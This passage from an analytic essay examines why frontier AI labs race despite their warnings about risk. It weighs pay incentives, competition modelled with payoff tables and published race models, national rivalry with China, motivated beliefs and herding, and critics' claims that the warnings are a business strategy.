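Companies that name each other may already be fierce rivals. An earlier version of the study, *The Effect of Peer Group Overlap in Executives’ RPE Contracts*, partly addresses this with data on 181 companies from 2012 to 2014. It looks at companies in growing industries that a peer had just added to its list, a decision those companies didn't make. The following year, they made more competitive moves than similar companies with no mutual peers. Still, a peer might add a company because it expects to compete fiercely with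 it. The researchers also found that relative pay made little difference when companies didn't name each other.

Bongioanni, Pellegrino and Shen (2025), in *Crushing the Competition*, give reason to think the overall effect is small. They examined more than 350,000 executive pay contracts from 2006 to 2021 and found that only about 10 percent of the performance goals were measured relative to other companies. Many of those goals used a broad stock index as the comparison. These indexes contained nearly 500 companies on average, few of them close rivals, so starting a price war with one competitor would barely move the index.

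Bongioanni and colleagues then simulated an economy with these contracts and one in which pay depended only on a company's own results. The relative contracts raised output by 0.09 percent and cut markups, the ratio of prices to costs, by 0.06 percent. Customers gained slightly and profits fell slightly. The simulation covers only prices and quantities and holds products fixed, so it can't show whether relative pay makes companies rush out new products.

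### Rankings and rewards in AI

AI labs compete in conditions much like those in which Feichter and colleagues found the strongest link. The labs are few, they are in the same industry, and the public can rank their models by scores on the same tests. As with airlines, it also makes sense to compare labs with each other, because cheaper chips and published research help every lab, so a model's improvement over last year's partly reflects progress that its makers had little to do with.

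Unlike a payment, a place in a ranking affects a leader only if she cares about it for its own sake or if it brings in customers, money or staff. It plausibly brings in all three. Investors may prefer the leading lab, which can spend the extra money on computing power for its next model, and researchers may prefer to work there. Hiring a rival's best researcher would then both strengthen the lab and weaken the rival. If early success leads to later success in this way, a high ranking is worth more than the sales it brings. However, it is unclear how much money and talent move when a ranking changes, and an extra month spent on safety does not raise a lab's score on a test of coding or mathematics.

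Rivals' launches may also affect release dates. The new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in Mowshowitz's November 2026 newsletter are consistent with this, but companies that update their products often will sometimes release them at about the same time by chance. An internal decision to bring a launch forward because of a rival would be better evidence. Microsoft called the pace of its chatbot release "frantic", according to an early 2025 essay by Ethics Unwrapped, an educational project at the University of Texas. That supports the claim that companies hurried, but not that they were competing for first place.

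The essay also quotes a report on AI risks that the US government commissioned from the firm Gladstone AI. The report concluded that competitive pressure was pushing labs to invest in capabilities "at the expense of safety and security". This is more direct evidence that competition affects safety, but the pressure could come from fear of coming last rather than hope of coming first.

Some of the evidence about personal motives fits the explanation based on rewards for rank better than the rest. According to Ethics Unwrapped, Musk has said that if someone is going to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, he might as well try to be first. He evidently values being first, though the first half of the remark is closer to the competition explanation. A senior employee at an AI start-up put the chance that AI would end life as we know it at 50 percent.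 He said that in the meantime he got "a nice house and car", which he could have had without his company coming first.

The prediction that laggards gamble is harder to test. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many Americans saw the company as a follower that had suddenly caught up. Researchers who tried to make R1 behave harmfully succeeded every time, and Ethics Unwrapped suggests that DeepSeek may have kept costs down by sacrificing safety. That would fit a lab taking risks to catch up, but it would fit a lab with less money or less interest in safety equally well, and one model isn't enough evidence to tell which.

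These incentives are stronger the worse it is to come second rather than first. So far several frontier labs have coexisted, and large investors have backed more than one. Google owns part of Anthropic as well as DeepMind, so every dollar of value that DeepMind takes from Anthropic costs Google about 13 cents. This works like a small negative c for Google's owners, though not for a DeepMind researcher who wants to be first. A leader might still expect the last prize to be far larger than the earlier ones, for instance if she thought the first lab to automate its own research would stay ahead permanently. She would then face something like a deadline with an unknown date.

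## The view that competition alone explains the racing

No board can dismiss a founder who owns her whole lab. Even if she also has no bonus to earn and doesn't care how she ranks among her peers, she might still race, because if she slows down, a rival can take her customers while the danger to the world hardly falls. If most lab leaders act for this reason, companies could rewrite every employment contract in the industry without slowing the race.

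### Two labs and one prize

Suppose two such founders compete for a prize worth 100, perhaps the profits from the first AI that can do most office work. Each can develop her AI slowly or fast. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, but if only one goes fast, her chance is 80 percent. The risk of disaster is 2 percent if both go slowly, 6 percent if one goes fast and 10 percent if both do. A disaster destroys the prize, and each founder loses a further amount, L.

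If both go slowly, each founder can expect 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × L. When L is 200, that comes to 45. The same sum for the other cases gives these payoffs:

| A founder who goes... | if her rival goes slowly | if her rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| slowly | 45 | 6.8 |
| fast | 63.2 | 25 |

Each founder does better by going fast, whatever the rival does, so both go fast and get 25 each when they could have had 45 each by both going slow. This is a coordination problem, because slowing down would help both founders only if they did it together. Neither founder has misjudged the risk. Each could sincerely campaign for a law that slowed them both and still keep racing until it passed.

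Fear of disaster can still end the race if the loss, L, is big enough. Going fast raises a founder's expected winnings by 26.2 but adds 4 percentage points to the risk of disaster, so it stops being worthwhile once 4 percent of L exceeds 26.2, which happens when L is above 655. Each founder then does better by going slowly, even if her rival goes fast.

But L covers only the founder's own losses. A disaster that killed thousands of strangers might cost her 200 in lawsuits and lost business, so she would race even though everyone else's losses would far exceed 655.

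### When the owner would slow and the manager would not

Now let L be 700, and let one of the owners hire a manager. The manager gains as much as the owner if the lab wins, but she can lose at most 100, because she can only lose her job, her savings and her good name. (If her gains and losses were both a hundredth of this size, she would make the same choice.)

| | Owner's payoff | Manager's payoff |
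|---|---|---|
| Slow, rival slow | 35 | 47 |
| Fast, rival slow | 33.2 | 69.2 |
| Slow, rival fast | −23.2 | 12.8 |
| Fast, rival fast | −25 | 35 |

In either case, the owner would go slowly and the manager would go fast. This is an agency problem, and the owner could solve it with a contract that made the manager share her losses in full. When L is 200, the same contract would achieve nothing, because the owner wants to race too. A law that made labs pay for more of the harm they cause could work whether or not the owner wants to race, since it would raise L for the owner herself.

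Competition and investors' judgment may be hard to separate in real labs, because even a founder whom nobody can fire needs investors to keep paying for computing power. Martin notes that AI stocks fell in the week after the lab heads called for pacing. A founder who raced to keep her funding would be responding to competition, but the competition would affect her through her investors' judgment.

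A founder's choice also depends on how much one lab's speed adds to the risk. If going fast added 0.01 percentage points instead of 4, the loss L would have to exceed about 294,000 before a founder slowed down. If it added nothing, a founder wouldn't slow down however large the loss was.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) studies a race of that last kind, in which the least cautious competitor alone determines the risk. In the two-lab example, the chance of disaster would then be 10 percent if either lab went fast. A founder whose rival is going fast faces the same danger whatever she does, so she may as well compete for the prize. But if her rival is going slowly, going fast raises the risk from 2 percent to 10 percent, and a founder with an L of 700 would rather go slowly too. Two such founders could both go slowly without any law or contract if each trusted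 the other to do the same.

Trust may be hard to establish because, in Polborn's model, the competitor who most wants to win determines how much caution is possible. If she would abandon caution, the others gain nothing by holding back. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, is similarly pessimistic, concluding that a race to human-level AI will stop only if those who cause the ruin have to bear the losses.

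### Why more labs may mean more danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) introduced this way of modelling AI development in *Racing to the precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each team's precautions reduce its chance of winning. Only the winner's precautions affect whether disaster follows, because the other teams stop work once one has succeeded. A team has less reason to be careful the more it gains by being first.

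*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) develops this idea with a model in which firms divide limited resources, such as computing power and staff, between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays arrival. As more firms enter the model, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so the same total resources produce a faster and more dangerous race.

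The model also has a critical market size above which firms expect to lose, rather than gain, from achieving artificial general intelligence, yet still race. The two-lab example can produce the same result. If L is 500, two founders who both go fast can expect −5 each, so both would be better off if neither had started. But a founder who slowed down alone could expect −11.2. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit these firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

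Competition could explain why leaders warn about AI while spending billions on it. They might think the race is bad for everyone, including their own shareholders, and still have no better option than to take part. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, since a lab is less likely to fall behind by being careful if the same rule binds every lab.

In the Chicago model, giving every firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence closer, but the effect on safety depends on the number of competitors. The extra money makes the race more dangerous if that number is above the critical size, but if it is below, firms may spend enough of the money on safety to reduce the danger.

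In Polborn's earlier model, adding firms can have the opposite effect. A single developer is safest, but two competitors can be more reckless than five if the prize is small compared with what they would lose in a catastrophe. With more competitors, a little extra speed is less likely to change who wins. In both models, rivalry creates the danger, but they differ on whether a merger between two of five labs would reduce it.

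### How much slower labs would go under a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much difference competition might make. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much computing power to spend on making its models more capable, and cares only about its own value as a company. The labs have no managers with separate interests, so none of the racing in the model comes from an agency problem.

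Three competing labs get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that served their joint financial interests, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. With two competing labs the chance is 53 percent, and with four or five it is 81 percent. These results don't require overwhelming rewards for speed. A lab one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three were level.

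The competing labs differ from labs under the common rule in two ways, and they race at full speed only when both apply. Speed helps a lab take the prize from its rivals, and each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, because the other two bear the rest. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 12 percent if arriving early no longer affected who won, and to 33 percent if the labs still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger from its own research.

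These numbers illustrate the argument but can't confirm it. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the advantage of arriving early at the level that would make labs race that fast. If the advantage were half as decisive, the labs would take 29 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent.

How much one cautious lab can achieve depends partly on how its rivals respond. In the Chicago model, competitors slow down when a firm convincingly commits to moving slowly. In Gan's model, rivals slow down if the prize for winning is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps anyway, and speed up if it is small. Gan still finds that one lab's restraint does much less than a rule for all of them.

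### When rivals might hold back without a rule

In most of these models each lab chooses its speed once. Real labs can watch each other and adjust, which gives them a way to enforce restraint. Suppose the two founders with an L of 200 play every year for a new prize, and disasters are damaging but survivable. A founder who starts racing while her rival stays slow gains 18.2 in the first year. If her rival then races too, she loses 20 in every later year, so she does better to stay slow unless she is very impatient. But if her rival takes three years to notice, she gains 54.6 before her losses begin.

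In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analysed a more realistic version in which two profit-seeking firms can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and holding back can be equilibria, so firms with the same incentives might do either, depending on what each expects of the other.

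Competition therefore doesn't make racing inevitable, even among firms that care only about profit. It explains the labs' conduct better if their leaders think the risk to their own companies is fairly low, or expect rivals to race regardless. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide what their AI can do until they release it, because a firm can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. Labs do keep their newest models private for a time. With more than two labs, each would also have more rivals to watch.

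### An experiment with no employer watching

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race when they answer to nobody. They recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom completed the study, and paired them anonymously as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either a safe method, which moved them one step forward, or an unsafe one, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid slightly more. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

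The unsafe method carried a risk of losing everything, but only for a player who won or tied. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which she had chosen it, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on her group. When the maximum was 90 percent, two players who always chose the unsafe method could expect about 7 points each from a nine-round game, compared with 59 each if both always chose the safe one. But a player who chose the unsafe method just once, against an opponent who never did, would win the whole prize with a 10 percent risk of losing everything, for an average of about 99 points.

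Participants took a lot of risk in every group. From the second round on, they chose the unsafe method 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had wrongly predicted more caution at 90 percent than at 60. They had also predicted that participants' general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, would affect their choices, but found no sign that it did.

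The opponent's behaviour mattered more. When the opponent chose the unsafe method, the odds that the participant would choose it in the next round more than doubled. For a participant who otherwise had a 50 percent chance of choosing the unsafe method, this would raise the chance to about 70 percent.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After rounds in which both players had been safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. But that result only just reached statistical significance, and it disappeared when the researchers left first-round choices out of the analysis. After a participant's own unsafe choice, being further behind was estimated to lower the odds of another.

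Participants in the experiment had no boss or career to worry about and risked only their own winnings, so people evidently don't need an agency problem to take large risks in a race. This supports the idea that an owner would race too, but it doesn't show that competition made participants reckless, because no group played without a rival. The prize also went to whoever finished first, so simply wanting to win could have led to the same choices.

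Playing a short online game for a few pounds is very different from running a lab. A participant could remove all danger to herself by choosing the safe method every time, which no lab leader can do while rivals race. The researchers also had not planned the analyses behind the findings about opponents and falling behind, and choices in each round depended on earlier rounds, so the links may not be causal.

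### Racing against China

Countries can face the same problem as companies. Polborn recalls that scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending mankind, but later settled on a limit of about three in a million. Calculations put the risk slightly lower, and the work went on. Polborn calls that degree of precision "pure fantasy", since the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. The scientists were not competing for profit, but some, including Hans Bethe, were convinced there was no danger.

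The present-day version of this argument is that the United States can slow its AI development only as far as its lead over China allows. If the lead is six months and American labs halve their pace while Chinese labs keep going, the lead is gone after a year. Continuing the slowdown after that would let a government that Americans may trust less than their own companies get the technology first.

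In a January 2026 essay that Semafor summarised, Amodei wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In May Anthropic stated that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". Others have cited this competition as a reason not to slow down at all. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI, who in 2024 called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful".

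Critics reply that a lead in months is the wrong measure. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times China's computing power for AI. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, so it could speed up again quickly after slowing down. The advantage would shrink if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate, a possibility Parrack considers. But if four American labs split the US total equally, each would still have more than twice China's total. A bigger worry is that the export controls on chips that the advantage depends on might fail.

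How much a slowdown would reduce America's lead also depends on what it involves. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. That is a good answer to people who oppose safety tests because of China, but it doesn't show that America could safely halve its pace. *America First* suggests that measures to slow American AI would probably also slow the open models that foreign labs release, which trail the leading models by only months. If those labs rely partly on American progress, the six-month lead in the example would last longer than a year.

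The China argument also explains less of the labs' conduct than it may seem to. It gives America a reason to keep at least one lab ahead of China's best, but it gives Anthropic no reason to release a model sooner because OpenAI has released one. An American lab that ranked second at home but ahead of every Chinese lab could slow down without giving China the lead. If it kept racing, it would probably be because of its American rivals.

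It is also unclear whether China would keep racing if America offered to slow down with it, though the way Americans make the offer may not help. A commentary in Huxiu's *美国AI巨头集体呼吁放慢前沿模型能力* (2026) reads Amodei's proposal as a willingness to slow down for safety only if China can't narrow the gap, and calls the invitation to join a trap. Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed also saw it as an attempt to contain their country. The country that is behind would have little reason to agree to a slowdown that kept it there, just as a lab in second place would have little reason to accept such a rule.

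## The view that leaders are acting on their own judgment

Leaders may be building AI at roughly the speed they think right, even though reputation, rank and competition would all push them to go faster than that. They might believe that their own lab makes everyone safer, they might have talked themselves into believing it, or they might never have believed their own warnings.

### Taking part to make AI safer

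Amodei argues that a careful lab can improve the whole industry by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He restated the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), where he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the danger depends on how carefully companies train, test and safeguard their models. If so, a careful company might do more good by building AI than by staying out.

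Other companies can copy the safety methods that such a lab publishes, and its reports on risk help the public oversee the industry. Its good practices also attract staff, which gives rivals a reason to adopt them. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. In an earlier essay, Amodei also welcomed that other labs had come to support policies Anthropic had advocated for years. But they may have done so because AI had visibly become more dangerous, not because of Anthropic's example.

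Amodei says that a leading lab has more influence over the others, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that a lab that is behind can still influence its rivals for the better, though less strongly.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if the careful lab stays out. If it joins and leads, its example cuts that chance by 30 percent, but the faster race then raises it by 30 percent, which leaves 9.1 percent (10 × 0.7 × 1.3). If it settles for second place, its example cuts the chance by only 20 percent, but the extra speed adds only 10 percent, which leaves 8.8 percent. The lab would then do best to join without trying to lead. If its standards were lower and its example as leader cut the chance by only 10 percent, leading would raise the chance to 11.7 percent, and staying out would be better.

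Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as well as to the top, and so encourages other labs to do both. He considers Anthropic's "top" to be "woefully inadequate", and points out that by Amodei's own account the company could set an example from second place. He also worries that job candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters to recruits. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* argues that the company's early researchers significantly sped up AI from the start and gave flawed safety reasons for doing so.

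Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, thinks such critics misunderstand the race. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he says they imagine that everyone would like to go slowly and goes fast only to beat the others. In his view, too many of those building AI "don't want to slow down". If he is right, most labs would keep going even if they knew their rivals would stop, which contradicts both the competition explanation and Russell's belief that every lab chief wants to disarm. But within a year the heads of four labs had endorsed pacing, which counts against Karnofsky's view if they meant it.

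If leaders race in order to make AI safer, their speed should depend on how careful their rivals are. The two founders in the previous section wanted the prize for themselves, so each would race as hard against a careful rival as against a reckless one. A leader who mainly wanted AI to be safe would slow down if a lab at least as careful as hers took the lead, and she might help it. She would also give up profit to make her rivals safer, while a leader who feared for her job would avoid doing so.

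Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

### Believing what it is convenient to believe

A leader has to accept that a more careful lab exists before giving way to it. A commenter on the essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* is worried that people at so many AI companies think their own company would use power better than whichever one replaced it. They can't all be right. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, similarly writes that each lab head has convinced himself that the fate of humanity depends on his company getting there first. These may be motivated beliefs, held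 sincerely but shaped partly by what is convenient or profitable to believe.

Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, showed how such beliefs can spread through an organisation. In his model, people working together on a risky project all receive the same bad news about it. Each can accept the news or deny it, by ignoring it or explaining it away. Denial lets them feel hopeful for a while but also leads them to carry on with work they should drop.

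Suppose the project is a lab's plan to expand as fast as possible. If the plan is sound, each employee will gain 100. If it is unsound and everybody carries on, each will lose 100, 20 from her own work and 80 from her colleagues'. Then news arrives that the plan is unsound. If an employee's colleagues accept the news, they stop, and she can accept it too without expecting any loss. If they deny it, accepting it means knowing she will lose 80 whatever she does, while denying it lets her look forward to gaining 100.

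Carrying on would in reality leave her 25 points worse off, 20 from the harm her own work does and 5 from the effort. Suppose that looking forward to a point is worth a fifth as much to her as getting one.

| | Colleagues accept the news | Colleagues deny it |
|---|---|---|
| What she expects if she accepts the news | 0 | −80 |
| What she expects if she denies it | 100 | 100 |
| Value to her of the happier expectation | 20 | 36 |
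| Cost to her of carrying on | 25 | 25 |

She therefore accepts the news if her colleagues accept it and denies it if they deny it. The same people with the same news could end up in either shared realism or shared denial, which Bénabou calls "Mutually Assured Delusion". The example assumes that denial convinces her completely. In his main version, people know that they tend to dismiss bad news, so they discount their own optimism, but shared denial can still occur.

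In this model, a person denies bad news because her colleagues' denial has made the truth more painful. She isn't copying them to protect her reputation or because they might know something she doesn't. If their optimism helped her instead, as when a sports team tries harder than its chances justify, the bad news would be easier to face and she would have less reason to deny it.

Frontier labs meet Bénabou's conditions for shared denial fairly well. He expects it where a new and complex technology is generally profitable but has a small chance of disaster, and where people can't easily escape the effects of one another's mistakes. An AI researcher can change employers, but that wouldn't protect her from a global catastrophe. Denial also tends to spread from leaders to staff, because a leader's decisions affect her staff more than theirs affect her. If a chief executive ignores a warning,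 her employees have more to fear, and so more reason to ignore the warning themselves.

Some of Bénabou's evidence comes from the housing bubble before the 2008 financial crisis. He cites a study which found that mid-level managers who worked on turning mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the bubble than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. The managers were risking their own money, so they probably weren't just exploiting clients with a product they distrusted. Banks' analysts also understood fairly well how such securities would perform if house prices fell, but they thought a fall very unlikely, even after prices had begun to drop across the country.

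This theory of denial doesn't fit AI leaders well, because they publicly warn about the risks themselves. If they are in denial, it is probably about something narrower, such as whether their own lab increases the risks. Amodei writes that "with the right choices" AI companies can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz argues that Amodei "has to take this position" because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy.

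But a convenient belief can also be true, and critics have motives too. Someone paid by donors who worry about AI has a reason to find AI worrying. Showing that a lab leader's belief is motivated would require evidence that it changes with her interests, or that she treats good and bad news differently.

### Who joins and who leaves

A lab's staff can also become more optimistic on average without anyone changing their mind. Suppose ten researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20 and 30 percent, an average of 10. If the three most worried refuse to work at a lab, the other seven average about 5 percent.

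An OpenAI employee who commented on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* wrote that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join the company, and that those who care a lot often leave, largely because of stress. The essay lists selective hiring among the ways a company could end up taking a risk that almost none of its staff would choose.

Anthropic may attract a different group, since Amodei says many people joined because of its responsible practices. Hubinger, for example, works there despite his high estimate of the risk. Anthropic's staff could be both more worried about AI than most of the industry and more convinced that Anthropic helps, because people who doubted that it helps would have gone elsewhere. Founders select themselves in much the same way, since someone who thinks nobody should build powerful AI is unlikely to start a company to build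 it.

Shares in the company may strengthen these beliefs. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, a new employee planned to stay financially comfortable even if the shares lost value, but recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader asked why anyone should accept shares for a job that might involve judging whether further training was safe.

If profit shapes people's beliefs, a researcher should become less worried about her lab after receiving shares and more worried after selling them. If selection explains her optimism, she should have been optimistic before she joined, and her view need not change afterwards. Either way, she thinks her lab is doing the right thing, so making her job more secure wouldn't slow her work.

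The motivated version also implies that telling lab leaders the danger is even greater than they thought could make them less careful. Bénabou found that when people's fates are closely tied together, worse news can drive a previously realistic group into denial. In the two-lab race, by contrast, a big enough loss from disaster persuaded both founders to go slowly.

### Warnings as a business strategy

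Some critics think the labs' leaders do not mean what they say. In October 2025 Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to Lee (2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

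Sacks made the charge more specific when the labs called for pacing in September 2026. He told them to stop asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would override product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he called the fears about AI overblown and said, "I think this is becoming a panic."

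Expensive regulation can favour large companies. If audits cost every lab $50 million a year, a lab with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.1 percent of it on them, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million spends half. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) describes a loop in which Anthropic releases the most capable model it can, reports how dangerous such models are, and then demands rules that only a handful of labs can afford. But the paper also notes that New York's RAISE Act and similar bills use thresholds such as a $100 million training run. A law with such a threshold spares most start-ups, although it could still burden one trying to catch up with the leaders.

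Other critics see the warnings as marketing. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who talk of extinction are presenting their work as important enough to demand unprecedented investment, and that this distracts from harm AI is already doing. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. He thinks the risks may be real and that the warnings help to sell the product, "intentional or not", and he does not accuse the leaders of lying.

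The labs' defenders reply that warnings hurt the labs that issue them. Clark's essay drew a public attack from the White House, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Clark called the attack "perplexing." In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Trent reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun mockingly treated the order as Anthropic's reward for fear-mongering. The department cited national security without giving details, so it is uncertain whether Anthropic's warnings led to the order.

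Even if the warnings did cause these troubles, that wouldn't prove they were sincere. Companies buy advertising because they expect to earn more from it than they spend, and Anthropic could have issued the warnings for the same reason. Ruling out a commercial motive would require knowing that the warnings cost Anthropic more than they bring in, and both amounts are hard to measure.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, offers better reasons for doubt. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in technology. Many experts with nothing to sell are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, so a company can evidently raise money without frightening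 anyone. Still, leaders could exploit a fear they did not invent.

The details of the rules that leaders support reveal more about their motives. A leader trying to shut out competitors would oppose exempting small companies, since she wants the rules to burden them. A leader who was only waiting for her rivals to slow down could accept the exemption if the small companies were too far behind to overtake her. She should also accept a rule that slowed her own lab the most. Amodei's November proposals do not match Sacks's charge, at least on liability, because AI companies would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they had complied with the new law.

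### Critics who accept that the leaders are sincere

People can accept that leaders are sincere without trusting them to write the rules. Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, thinks people inside the labs believe their warnings but also consider themselves more gifted than everyone else, and so prefer to regulate themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he believes Amodei has a conscience, though he can't say the same of Altman or Musk. But he argues that Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) likewise wants the government to regulate AI but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

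Karpf's main example is Amodei's plan to let outside evaluators work inside the labs. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept those supervisors only because the government requires it. Karpf expects an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the Anthropic employee at the next desk to apply for a job at Anthropic soon. If Anthropic's funders pay her as much as an Anthropic employee earns, she depends on them. Either way, her independence would be in doubt even if everyone involved meant well.

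He also expects the labs to abandon any promise that becomes inconvenient. Trent reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause under certain conditions, arguing that less careful labs would take the lead if it slowed down alone. That reasoning follows from a sincere belief in the Race to the Top, but a leader who cared only about beating her rivals would have dropped the commitment too.

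## What studies of fund managers show about herding and risk-taking

Researchers have studied the reputation and rank explanations most closely in fund managers, because their work leaves unusually complete records. American mutual funds, which pool savers' money for a professional to invest, publish their returns and regularly disclose which shares they hold. Directories name each fund's manager and often give the year she graduated, from which researchers can estimate her age. Researchers can therefore see which shares a manager bought, how those shares performed and whether she still ran the fund a year later. When Chevalier and Ellison published *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* in 1999, they knew of no other direct evidence that career concerns affect any of managers' decisions except how hard to work.

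Records of fund holdings don't show what a manager thought of the shares she bought. Her holdings of a fashionable stock would look the same whether she admired the company or privately thought the price absurd. Nearly all of this research has that gap, which is serious when the question is why people act against their own judgment.

### How much fund managers herd

If managers copy one another, they should end up on the same side of a trade more often than chance would put them there. Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The impact of institutional trading on stock prices*, turned this idea into a measure that many later researchers adopted. For one company's stock in one quarter, it is:

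H = |B / (B + S) − p| − AF

Here B is the number of managers who increased their holding, S is the number who reduced it, and p is the proportion of purchases among all the managers' trades that quarter, across all stocks. The measure subtracts p so that a quarter in which everyone has new money to invest doesn't count as herding. AF is the average gap that chance alone would produce.

Suppose half of all trades in a quarter are purchases, and seven of the ten managers who trade a particular stock buy it. Their 70 percent is 20 points above the overall rate. If ten managers decided by coin toss, the average gap would be 12.3 points, so the herding measure, H, is 20 minus 12.3, or 7.7 percent. If 100 managers traded the stock and 70 bought it, the average gap from chance would be only 4 points, and H would be 16 percent. A stock that five managers bought and five sold would score −12.3 percent.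 Negative scores like this offset positive ones, so H should average about zero over many stocks if nobody herds.

Lakonishok and his colleagues studied the quarterly holdings of 769 American pension funds, run by 341 managers, from 1985 to 1989. Their herding measure, H, averaged 2.7 percent. In a quarter with equal numbers of purchases and sales, about 53 of every 100 managers trading the average stock would be on one side of the market and 47 on the other. The median was only 0.1 percent. Other managers' trades in a stock explained less than 1 percent of the variation in whether a given manager bought or sold it.

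These numbers surprised the researchers, who had picked a group they thought should herd because the managers competed for the same clients and the same company assessed their performance. Herding was stronger in the smallest companies' stocks, at 6.1 percent, than in the largest, at 1.6 percent. Managers have less public information about small companies, so they may learn more from watching each other. They may also herd to avoid blame. Lakonishok and colleagues suggest that a manager might sell an obscure stock when others do to avoid embarrassment, but could keep IBM without being criticized.

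The measure counts managers but not how much each one buys, and it tends to understate herding when few managers trade a stock. These pension funds also held almost nothing but shares, so the study could not detect managers crowding into the stock market as a whole.

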